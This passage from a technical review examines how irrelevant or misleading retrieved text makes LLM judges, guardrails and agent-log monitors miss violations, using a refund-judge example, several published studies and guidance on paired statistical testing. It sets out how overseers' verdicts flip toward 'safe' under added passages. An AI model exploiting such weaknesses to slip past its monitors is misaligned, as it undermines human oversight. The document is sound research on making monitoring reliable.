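The same calculation gives too low a figure when applied to the averages for all five guardrails, because the guardrails that flipped most also tended to have the highest share of negative flips. An average flip rate of 10.9% with 72% negative gives a net loss of 4.8 points, but She and colleagues report an average rise in missed queries of 7.3 points.

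Two invented guardrails show how this happens. Guardrail A flips on 20% of queries and 90% of its flips are negative, so it loses 16 points. Guardrail B flips on 2% and half are negative, so it loses nothing. Their average loss is 8 points. But their average flip rate is 11% and their average negative share is 70%, which together give a loss of only 4.4 points. In general, with bars for averages across guardrails:

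$$\overline{f(2n-1)} = \bar f\,(2\bar n - 1) + 2\,\text{cov}(f,n)$$

The covariance is positive when flip rate and negative share rise together. Calculating the net loss for each guardrail before averaging accounts for this covariance. Even so, the average is a poor guide for choosing a guardrail, since Llama Guard 4's loss is more than twice the average.

### A study that found little effect

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, had 13 judges decide whether user requests were safe. They used 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and 194 English requests that refer to slang or events from after July 2024. Human annotators had written short notes explaining the unfamiliar terms. In one note, they explained that "LeBron" had become a euphemism for masturbation.

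Each judge received the requests without a note, with the correct note, and with a note from another request. On the English set, the correct notes raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06. F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. The wrong notes barely changed F1 for most judges on both sets, and the researchers concluded that judges are robust to irrelevant context.

This looks like a contradiction of She and colleagues, and the choice of models can't fully explain it, because Llama Guard 4 and GPT-oss-20B took part in both studies. The set-ups differed in several other ways:

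| | She and colleagues | Alloula and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6,795 harmful queries | 973 requests, both safe and unsafe |
| Added text | Five Wikipedia passages of at least 1,000 characters | A short note about another request |
| Position of the text | Inside the user's message | After the conversation |
| Main measure | Flip rate, and share of harmful queries missed | F1 |

The measure is probably part of the explanation, because F1 can stay the same while verdicts flip if the gains and losses cancel out. Individual verdicts did flip in Alloula et al. Judges given a note kept the same verdict on more than 70% of the multilingual requests, and flips were about twice as common on the English set. The judges that changed their verdicts most with correct notes also changed them most with irrelevant notes. Mixing safe and unsafe requests makes cancelling more likely, because a push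 towards "safe" adds misses but removes false alarms. The main set in She et al. had no safe queries, so there were no false alarms to remove.

Two other studies show how large this cancelling can be. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions, and ran every question 20 times with them and 20 times without. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Mistral-Large-3's overall accuracy fell by 3 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 53 points. GPT-5.5 was much steadier. Its overall accuracy changed by less than 1 point on all four sets tested, while its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by between 4 and 12 points. The losses on the worst tenth exclude the researchers' estimate of random variation. These models were answering questions rather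 than judging, and most had reasoning switched off.

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, found the same pattern in 13 judges that read both text and images. The judges had to choose one of four labels for how literally a sentence used a phrase such as "kicked the bucket", based on the sentence alone. An accompanying image changed 20.5% of labels when it matched the sentence's meaning and 19.4% when it showed the opposite meaning. Agreement with human annotators was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one, so a tester who measured only agreement would have missed the changed labels. Of the labels that differed between the two images, only 37% had shifted towards what the image showed.

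The position of the text may matter too. She and colleagues put the passages inside the user's message, which the guardrail was asked to assess. A guardrail could reasonably treat a message that is mostly encyclopaedia text as mostly harmless. Alloula and colleagues put their notes outside the conversation, where a judge could more easily recognise them as background. But position can't be the whole explanation either, since telling the guardrails to ignore the passages only slightly reduced the flips.

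Length is a less likely explanation, because She and colleagues found that the first passage caused most of the flips and later ones added few. The content may have contributed. Wikipedia passages are uniformly harmless in tone, while notes about slang sometimes describe sexual or hateful terms, so they might push some verdicts towards "safe" and others towards "unsafe".

Neither study varied only the position or only the tone of the added text, so it isn't clear how much each affects the verdicts. Running Llama Guard 4 and GPT-oss-20B on the same set of requests, with the same text placed once inside the message and once after it, would show how much position matters. Until someone runs this test, the flat F1 scores are weak evidence that a judge is safe from irrelevant text, and the 24% flip rate is evidence of a problem with one guardrail in one set-up.

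### Judges that check answers against documents or read agents' logs

Unlike the guardrails, which could ignore the documents and still be right, a judge that checks an answer against its source has to use that source. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this task, ContextualJudgeBench, in *Does Context Matter?* It contains 2,000 pairs of responses, each with a question or instruction and the text that the responses should rely on. The judge picks the better response by checking first whether refusing to answer was right, then which response is more faithful to the text, then which is more complete, and finally which is more concise.

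The researchers gave each judge every pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and counted it as correct only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. These models are well behind current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what a judge can do today.

When the text contained the answer, o1 correctly preferred the substantive response to a refusal in 96.0% of pairs, but when the answer was missing, it correctly preferred the refusal in only 48.4%. For o3-mini, another OpenAI model, the figures were 95.2% and 34.4%. Irrelevant retrieval leaves the judge with text that lacks the answer. If a search returns only the Canadian clause and the memo, an honest assistant should say it can't find the Irish rule, and these judges would often have preferred an assistant that invented one. The benchmark has no condition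 without the text, though, so it doesn't measure how many errors the text caused.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether six of the judges had reached their correct verdicts for the right reasons. They had GPT-4o read the judges' explanations, and when they counted only verdicts that rested on the right criterion, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. A refund judge that correctly flags a reply, but does so because of the exchange clause, would also pass an ordinary accuracy test. So it is worth having the judge name the clause it used and checking a sample of correct verdicts by hand.

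For agents' logs, the Judge Reliability Harness offers ready-made software. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe how one model plans edits to a recorded agent run, a second makes them, and a person reviews the result. Some edits introduce a violation of the rules, and others bring the run into line with them. The researchers edited 16 runs in each direction and gave them to four judges:

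| Judge | Violations missed | Corrected runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same accuracy, 81%, but err in opposite directions. With so few runs, even this comparison is uncertain. The harness doesn't add retrieved text, but it includes checks that a retrieval test should also use, such as sending identical cases several times and changing only the layout. On one set of harmful requests, repeated verdicts matched the expected one 38% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. If a judge's verdicts change that much when its input stays the same, comparing a single run with retrieved text to a single run without it is very weak evidence of the text's effect.

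### Building the test cases

Every bad case needs to be paired with a good case that resembles it as closely as possible, because otherwise an overseer that flags everything would look perfect. For *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,505 examples of misbehaviour by AI systems and paired each with an acceptable response to the same task, such as an insecure program with a secure one that has the same function. One monitor that they had fine-tuned on biased answers missed few cases of almost any type, but it also wrongly flagged between 64% and 93% of the acceptable responses. Across the 22 models they compared, those that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms.

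In the refund case, the distracting passage determines which twins are useful. The current Irish clause allows 14 days and the Canadian clause allows 30:

| Day of request | Assistant's reply | Correct verdict | Verdict under the Canadian clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Refund granted | FLAG | PASS |
| 20 | Refund refused | PASS | FLAG |
| 10 | Refund granted | PASS | PASS |
| 10 | Refund refused | FLAG | FLAG |

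The two requests on day 20 test whether the content of the Canadian clause changes the verdict. On day 10 both clauses lead to the same verdict, so a flip must come from something else, such as the longer input or chance. Comparing the flip rates on the two days shows how much of the effect comes from the clause's content.

The test should also include some borderline cases. Zhang and colleagues found that adding irrelevant text was somewhat more likely to change a model's answer when the model was already uncertain, although uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. They also found almost no correlation between the questions affected in one model and those affected in another. A list of fragile cases from one judge will therefore be of little use for another, and the builder should rerun the whole set after changing the model.

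### Separating flips from noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a verdict can change between two identical runs. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0 reduces the variation, but Alloula and colleagues still saw some at that setting and ran every test with five random seeds.

If a judge flags a case with probability $p$ on each run, two identical runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. For a case the judge flags 90% of the time, that is 18%, which is higher than most of the flip rates She and colleagues measured. Comparing majority verdicts from five runs each lowers the disagreement rate to about 1.7%. If the deployed judge will run only once per case, the builder should also record the share of individual runs that are wrong, because the majority verdict makes the judge look more consistent than it will be in use.

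The simplest way to measure the noise is to run the baseline twice and count the verdicts that flip. If 4% of verdicts differ between the baseline runs and 11% differ when the builder adds the passages, the passages account for roughly 7 points. Zhang and colleagues use a more careful method. They repeatedly draw imaginary "with text" and "without text" groups from the baseline runs alone, then subtract the average difference between those groups from the measured effect. They describe the result as a correction for noise rather than an exact estimate of the effect.

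A third condition, with a harmless change to the prompt, is also useful. Omar and colleagues kept the image and deleted only the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6% of labels, compared with about 20% for adding the image. For the refund judge, the change could be a reworded instruction or different spacing. If that flips as many verdicts as the Canadian clause does, the judge is unstable in general and better retrieval won't fix it.

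### McNemar's test

Once each case has one verdict per condition, McNemar's test shows whether the retrieved text did more harm than good. It uses only the flips, which statisticians call discordant pairs, because cases with the same verdict in both conditions carry no information about the direction of change. If the text had no net effect, each flip would be equally likely to be negative or positive, like the toss of a coin. With $b$ negative and $c$ positive flips, the usual statistic is:

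$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so 23 negative and 8 positive flips, which give $14^2/31 = 6.3$, are a significant result. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses this version of the test for 25 flips or more. For fewer, it uses an exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly.

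Claude Opus 4.5 missed three more violations than GPT-4o on only 16 edited agent runs. Even if the two judges disagreed on just those three runs, the exact version of the test gives a probability of 0.25, the same as three fair coin tosses all landing the same way, so the difference could easily be chance.

The builder should run the test separately on bad cases and clean twins. Suppose a set of harmless passages pushes the judge towards PASS, producing 23 negative and 8 positive flips on the bad cases, but 8 negative and 23 positive flips on the twins. Pooling the results gives 31 of each, so McNemar's test shows no effect. The test would also show no effect on the bad cases alone if they had equal numbers of negative and positive flips, even if there were many of both. The report on a judge should therefore give the flip rate as well as the test result.

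### How many cases to use

The number of cases depends on how often each type of flip occurs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for paired tests. If $r_-$ is the expected rate of negative flips and $r_+$ the expected rate of positive flips, it becomes:

$$N = 7.85 \times \frac{r_- + r_+ - (r_- - r_+)^2}{(r_- - r_+)^2}$$

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. The numerator is the variance of a score that is 1 for a negative flip, −1 for a positive flip and 0 for an unchanged verdict.

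Suppose the shop wants to detect an effect with 6% negative and 2% positive flips. The difference is 0.04, so $N = 7.85 \times (0.08 - 0.0016)/0.0016$, which is about 385 bad cases. With a clean twin for each, two conditions and five runs per condition, the test needs 7,700 calls to the judge. Smaller effects quickly become expensive:

| Negative flips | Positive flips | Bad cases needed | Flips expected |
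|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6% (Llama Guard 4) | 2.4% | 44 | 11 |
| 6% | 2% | 385 | 31 |
| 3% | 1% | 778 | 31 |
| 3% | 2% | 3,917 | 196 |

The first row underestimates the number of cases needed, because the formula is an approximation that works poorly with so few flips. If 44 cases produced 9 negative and 2 positive flips, the exact test would give a probability of 0.065, which just misses significance. Around 100 cases would be a safer minimum, even for a large effect.

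A test that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of ways to reduce bias in judges, used 400 pairs and estimated that it needed roughly 40 to 50 flips to reach significance. It advises readers to treat a non-significant result as a lack of evidence at that sample size, not as proof of no effect.

Standard sample-size calculators can also lead users to the wrong number. In Kotawala's example, one system is right 65% of the time and the other 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, and the correct sample size is 1,028 cases. Three of the five formulas and tools compared, including the popular program G*Power, lead to 515 if the user multiplies their result for unpaired groups by one minus the correlation. The error comes from this shortcut, which leaves out half of the variance, and not from the tools.

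The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the shop writes 385 refund cases from only ten policy clauses, a judge that misreads one clause will fail dozens of cases, and the test will look more precise than it is. In Kotawala's analysis of a public ranking of language models, the benchmark could not reliably separate 4 of 9 neighbouring pairs, or 6 of 9 after accounting for correlation between questions on the same subject. Drawing cases from many clauses helps more than writing more variations on the same few.

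Testing several kinds of passage also requires more cases, because each extra test is another chance of finding an effect that isn't there. For five kinds, a simple correction is to test each at the 1% significance level instead of 5%. In the example with 6% negative and 2% positive flips, this raises the number of bad cases needed from 385 to 573.

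## Choosing the model that judges: size, capability and longer reasoning

If retrieved text misleads a judge, an obvious remedy is a stronger model, but "stronger" can mean more parameters, greater general capability (higher scores on ordinary tests with clean inputs), or more reasoning effort. Reasoning effort is how much reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and builders can often set it for each call. A new release usually changes all three at once, so comparing it with an older model doesn't show which change mattered. Comparing several sizes from one family, or one model at several effort settings, is more informative.

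### Larger models from the same family

The NoisyBench benchmark by Lee and colleagues has 2,766 problems from eleven existing tests. Three tests cover answering questions from retrieved documents, three cover reasoning, three cover alignment (such as social bias), and two cover using software tools. Each problem appears in four conditions: alone, with random documents, with random chat logs, and with a hard negative. Most of the added texts are longer than 12,000 tokens, so the drops in performance include the effect of longer input.

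The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, whatever the kind of distractor. The biggest improvement came between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, while the 14-billion and 32-billion models had nearly identical results. Within this family, replacing a very small judge with a larger one would therefore help much more than replacing a medium-sized one.

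There is less evidence on overseers. In the guardrail study by She and colleagues, GPT-oss-120B flipped its verdict less often than GPT-oss-20B on both queries and responses. That agrees with the Qwen3 result, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

Very small models may lose correct answers when given any passages, even ones that contain the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) looked at questions that models could already answer from memory. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, adding passages that contained the answer turned about as many correct answers wrong as adding noisy ones. Telling the models they could ignore the passages hardly helped. Qwen2.5-3B answered 19.5% of 200 questions correctly with no passages, 12.0% when told to use them, and 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped. Better search may therefore do little for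 a judge of this size. The control with only the current Irish clause would show whether a judge has this problem.

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open models on logic puzzles. Each puzzle had a four-step chain of rules ("if A then B", "if B then C"), a starting fact, and a question about whether the end of the chain was true. They mixed in up to 128 irrelevant rules. With 32 irrelevant rules, all but one model still answered at least 95% of the puzzles correctly, and nine did so with 128. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B made no mistakes with 128. Each condition had only 20 puzzles, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84%.

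This test is also easier than it looks. The irrelevant rules never used the names in the chain, so a model could ignore them by matching names. The correct answer was always "True", so a model that always gave this answer would have scored 100%, which is the same flaw as in a judge test with no clean twins.

The models did much worse when the researchers added a premise that contradicted a step in the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. Six of the seven models trained to answer directly never gave that answer, and the seventh gave it in 0.3% of trials. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Some of these failures may come from the prompt, which didn't tell the models what to answer if premises conflicted. Still, a judge that receives both the current and the previous Irish clause faces a similar conflict, and good results with irrelevant rules don't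 show that it can handle conflicting ones.

### Better scores on clean tests

Lee and colleagues also compared seven models on all eleven tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average with clean inputs, but hard negatives reduced that average by 38.3%, compared with 35.4% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest drop was 80.6%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. These are relative drops in the harmonic mean of the test scores $x_1, \dots, x_{11}$:

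$$H = \frac{11}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_{11}}}$$

A score near zero makes its fraction very large, so one bad result can dominate the average. The small DeepSeek model's score on a retail tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Leaving out that test would reduce its overall drop from 81% to 51%. The table gives the ordinary (arithmetic) means of the published scores, with the drop calculated both ways:

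| Model | Clean inputs | With hard negatives | Drop in ordinary mean | Drop in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 57.0 | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 57.1 | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 75.4 | 59.8 | 21% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 54.2 | 26% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 63.5 | 40.5 | 36% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 40.3 | 36% | 44% |
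| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 26.8 | 45% | 81% |

On ordinary averages, the three models that scored lowest on clean inputs also had the largest drops, so capability does seem to help. Among the four strongest models, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the highest clean score and the largest drop. It still scored higher than Flash with hard negatives, and that score matters more to a builder than the size of the drop. GPT-oss-120B scored highest of the seven with hard negatives, although it came third on clean inputs.

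Most of the difference between how far GPT-oss-120B's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell comes from two tests of answering questions from several documents. Gemini fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one and from 87.3 to 37.4 on the other, while GPT-oss-120B fell from 77.0 to 72.4 and from 85.0 to 64.3. Gemini had written hard negatives for some of the tests, which might have affected its results, but these two tests came with their own hard negatives. On the other nine tests, the two models lost about the same amount. An average over many tasks can therefore hide a weakness in the one task that resembles the judge's work.

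The scores also overstate how well a judge would do if it ran only once per case. For nine of the eleven tests, Lee and colleagues used pass@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

In the paper's table, random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 90.0, and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 87.0. Hard negatives lowered the scores much further, to 60.5 and 33.7. The paper's text attributes these larger drops to random distractors, which contradicts the table.

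Harmless text can also move different models' refusal rates in opposite directions. When Lee and colleagues added random documents to jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), Gemini 2.5 Pro's average refusal rate rose from 38% to 49%, while GPT-oss-120B's fell from 82% to 76%. These models were deciding whether to comply, not labelling requests for someone else, but a builder comparing guardrails should expect similar variation.

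Clean accuracy is a poor guide to stability in newer models too. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, at 81.2% and 80.2%. With meaningless words in front of the questions, GPT-5.4 lost 26 points on its worst-affected tenth of the questions, and GPT-5.5 lost 10. Training can also raise capability and instability together. On an older version of the test, the assistant version of Gemma-4-12B scored 78.5% and its base model scored 58.5%, but the assistant version lost 41 points on its worst-affected tenth, while the base model lost 25.

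*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a model with 80 billion parameters. Training on long synthetic texts improved its scores on standard long-input benchmarks, but irrelevant documents still cut its factual accuracy by 30–40% until the developers trained it on such cases.

Other recent models have lost much less, as in the long-document test by Luo and colleagues. But that test used real documents, while most of the NoisyBench hard negatives were synthetic, so we can't attribute the smaller losses entirely to the newer models.

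Finally, when a judge can run its own searches, good performance on clean inputs may not carry over to inputs with distractors. Lee and colleagues gave models tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The tools improved scores on clean inputs, but with distractors the models did worse with tools than without them. The researchers suggest that the models relied too heavily on tool outputs and carried early mistakes into later steps.

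### Longer reasoning

More reasoning usually helps on hard problems, but it also gives a model more opportunities to use irrelevant information. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested this with very easy questions. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with irrelevant probability statements, and end by asking how many fruits there are, to which the answer was always 2.

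In one set-up, the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning, either by asking for a certain number of tokens or by using the model's built-in effort levels. In the other, they did not control it, and compared the shortest and longest of each model's five answers to the same question.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, whether the researchers set the reasoning budget or the model chose its own length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when it chose its own length and the prompt contained five distractors, but it showed no such fall when the researchers set the budget. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable. When the distractors were snippets of Python code, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% with larger budgets, while o3's improved.

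The researchers saw the models' written reasoning raise the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant details. The models also tended to try to use everything in the prompt, which is worrying in a judge because it may receive several passages it should ignore.

The researchers looked for tasks that would produce these failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are. On ordinary arithmetic tests, including Freda Shi's problems with irrelevant information, the same models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer.

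Lee and colleagues used the same method of ranking five answers to a question by length. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two tests and more accurate on two others. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every test and for every model. Harder questions needing more reasoning can't explain this, because the answers compared were to the same question. But this is still a correlation, because confusion may cause a model to write more, in which case cutting its reasoning short wouldn't necessarily correct the answer.

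Zhang and colleagues changed the effort setting directly and found that a little reasoning made models much steadier. Raising effort from none to low removed most of the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Asking the older GPT-4.1 to work step by step reduced its loss on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 20 points to 6. Raising effort from medium to high did not reduce this loss for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Those errors matter more than calculation errors for the refund judge, which does little arithmetic but has to choose the right clause.

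*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency for judges in ordinary conditions, so a low setting is a reasonable default. The builder should test it against no reasoning and a high setting, with misleading clauses in the prompt, since the best setting differs between models.

### Text that looks like an instruction

So far, larger models have mostly been harder to mislead. But *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that stray instructions mislead larger models more than smaller ones. Its benchmark, DistractionIF, gives a model a task such as translating a text or extracting names from it. The text contains three leftovers from ordinary work that look like instructions, such as an editor's note or a request to output JSON. None is an attack, and the model should treat them all as part of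 the text.

A response passes only if it meets all five criteria: it performs the task, ignores each of the three stray instructions, and keeps the right format. GPT-4o marked the responses, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgements for each of several models.

Without reasoning, the pass rate fell from 65.97% for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. Passing requires meeting all five criteria, which makes this drop look larger than the change in each one. The criteria are neither equally hard nor independent, but if they were, these pass rates would correspond to meeting each one about 92% and 82% of the time.

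Reasoning lowered the pass rate of small and medium-sized Qwen3 models that use all their parameters for every token, but raised it for the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The difference may come from architecture or training. Total size can't explain it, because the smallest mixture-of-experts model has 30 billion parameters, fewer than the 32 billion in the largest of the other models. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate architecture from scale.

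The decline with size also didn't extend to the strongest models in the study. Proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better than the open ones, although none resisted every stray instruction. The evidence that size hurts performance therefore comes from one model family, mainly with reasoning switched off.

### The shrinking margin

To explain the decline, Su and colleagues measured how natural each model found correct and distracted responses. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. For a response with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is:

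$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

The researchers collected 131 of the worst distracted responses from the 235-billion-parameter model and paired them with correct responses written by Gemini 3 Pro. They calculated the perplexity of each response under six smaller Qwen3 models. A model's "robustness margin" is its perplexity on the distracted responses divided by its perplexity on the correct ones. A high margin means that the distracted responses are much less predictable to the model than the correct ones.

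| Parameters | Correct responses | Distracted responses | Margin | The model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 | 1.76 |
| 1.7 billion | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 | 1.61 |
| 4 billion | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 | 1.53 |
| 8 billion | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| 14 billion | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| 32 billion | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 | 1.80 |

The margin shrinks as models grow from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models have more trouble telling the two kinds of response apart. But the distracted responses all came from the largest Qwen3 model. Larger Qwen3 models may write more like that model, which would make anything it wrote seem more natural to them. Repeating the measurement with that model's correct responses would help separate the two explanations.

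The models' own responses had a much lower perplexity than either of the other kinds, so the margin compares two texts that a model would rarely write. The margin also didn't track performance closely. After extra training, the 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 54% to 66% on prompts with the task and text in one message, while its margin rose only from 1.45 to 1.51. The margin is consistent with larger models being more inclined to obey stray instructions, but doesn't establish that they are.

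### Does capability help with false evidence and hurt with stray requests?

Together, these results could mean that more capable models are better at rejecting false evidence but more likely to act on text that resembles a request. Kukreja and colleagues found that, among small models, false statements influenced the larger ones less, which supports the first claim. The results of Su and colleagues support the second.

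Both halves have problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more to hard negatives than Flash did, and the proprietary models in DistractionIF did better than weaker open ones. A small model may also ignore a stray instruction because it doesn't notice it or can't carry it out. If a 0.6-billion-parameter model can't produce valid JSON on request, its failure to follow a stray instruction to produce JSON isn't a sign of good judgement.

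A direct test would give several sizes from one family the same refund cases with one of these passages:

- the Canadian refund clause, which is false evidence for an Irish case;
- the line "Approve all refund requests during the January sale", from the staff handbook;
- the car-park memo, as a control.

The passages should be similar in length, and the current Irish clause should always be present. In a separate run, the builder would give each model the handbook line as a real instruction, to test whether the model can follow it. The comparison should then use only the models that can.

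The first half of this interpretation would be wrong if larger models adopted the Canadian clause as often as smaller ones. The second half would be wrong if larger models that can follow the handbook line followed it no more often than smaller ones when it was only a retrieved passage. Some of the Qwen3 results suggest that the second half holds only when reasoning is off. Running the whole test with and without reasoning would check this.

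For now, this reading is a reason to test both kinds of passage, but it isn't enough to base the choice of model on. The stray instructions in DistractionIF mostly changed the language, format or style of a response. A judge that outputs PASS or FLAG has less room for such changes, and nobody has shown that the same scaling pattern applies to its verdicts.

Most of the models in these studies are well behind those of late 2026. The newest ones tested with irrelevant text include GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. There appear to be no comparable results for the strongest current models, either in independent tests or in system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models). A builder who uses one of the strongest models will have to measure how irrelevant text affects it.

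### A small judge for a stronger system

Many builders want a small, cheap judge because it has to read every output. This can work when the check is narrow. The refund judge only has to find the customer's country, pick the matching clause and count the days, which is easier than handling the whole conversation. But the stronger assistant may also have read the Canadian clause and written a fluent justification based on it. The small judge then sees the same wrong rule in both the retrieved text and the assistant's reply, so the test set should include replies that use the wrong clause to justify a decision.

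Running a small judge several times doesn't reliably make up for its size, because majority voting reduces errors on cases the judge usually gets right but increases them on cases it usually gets wrong. Suppose a misleading clause causes the wrong verdict in 20% of independent runs on one case. The majority verdict from five runs will then be wrong only 6% of the time. If the clause misleads the judge in 80% of runs, the majority will be wrong 94% of the time.

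Changing the model can also change how strict the judge is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, two models differed by an average of only 1.2 percentage points in accuracy but 23.2 points in leniency. On a set of borderline items, leniency ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A cheaper judge with almost the same accuracy might therefore miss many more wrongful refunds and raise fewer false alarms.

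Judges should be compared on their catch and false-alarm rates with realistic retrieved text in the prompt. Suppose the shop checks 10,000 replies, of which 500 are bad. With the usual mix of clauses in the prompt, a small judge catches 80% of the bad replies and a larger one catches 90%, with the same false-alarm rate. The larger judge therefore catches 50 more. If it costs €0.02 more per reply, the shop pays an extra €200, or €4 for each additional wrongful refund caught, which is worthwhile if the average refund is €60. If both judges catch 90%, the shop gains nothing by paying for the larger one, even if it does much better on clean benchmarks. Neither judge can apply the Irish clause if the search didn't return it.

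## Choosing what material the judge sees

A judge can find some errors only if it has the source, as with the reply about the cost of a second floor. Giving the judge as little text as possible reduces the risk that irrelevant text will spoil its verdict, but may also leave out a source it needs.

### Errors that only the source reveals

Kumar and colleagues measured how much judges' accuracy falls when the source is left out. They used LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that human annotators marked as supported or unsupported by a document, and asked three judges whether each of 1,100 of these claims was supported, once with the document and once without. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795 with the document, but between 0.565 and 0.587 without it, only slightly above chance.

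The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost about 17 times as much per input token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 10 times as much per output token. But Gemini scored 0.795 with the document, while Opus scored 0.587 without it. On this task, supplying the document helped far more than using a better judge. The comparison covers only three judges, though, and a stronger model might know more of the facts from memory.

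A judge without the source can also raise false alarms instead of missing errors. On FRANK, a set of news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones. A tester who measured only the share of wrong sentences flagged would conclude that the article made the judge worse.

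Checking an answer for internal contradictions is a poor substitute for checking it against its source. In a test on RAGTruth, a set of answers that language models wrote from supplied material, the share of errors found fell from 65% to 30% when the contradiction check replaced the source. The check missed errors because the wrong answers were internally consistent, even though they contradicted their sources.

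On some tasks, the source helped only slightly or made the judge worse. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. When the judge checked translations from English, seeing the English sentence lowered the share of errors it found by 7 points for German and 11 points for Russian. A builder should therefore confirm that the judge does better with the source than without it.

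When an agent carries out a task, the judge may also need the record of what the agent did. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. Four of the six fault types, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, left the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it wasn't distinguishing faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

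### A plausible but wrong document

These results could suggest that more context is always better. To test this, Kumar and colleagues replaced the source of each RAGTruth answer with the source of a different answer, similar in length and written for the same kind of task:

| What the judge saw besides the answer | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 12.4 |
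| Another answer's source | 76% | 20.9 |
| The right source | 92% | 7.5 |

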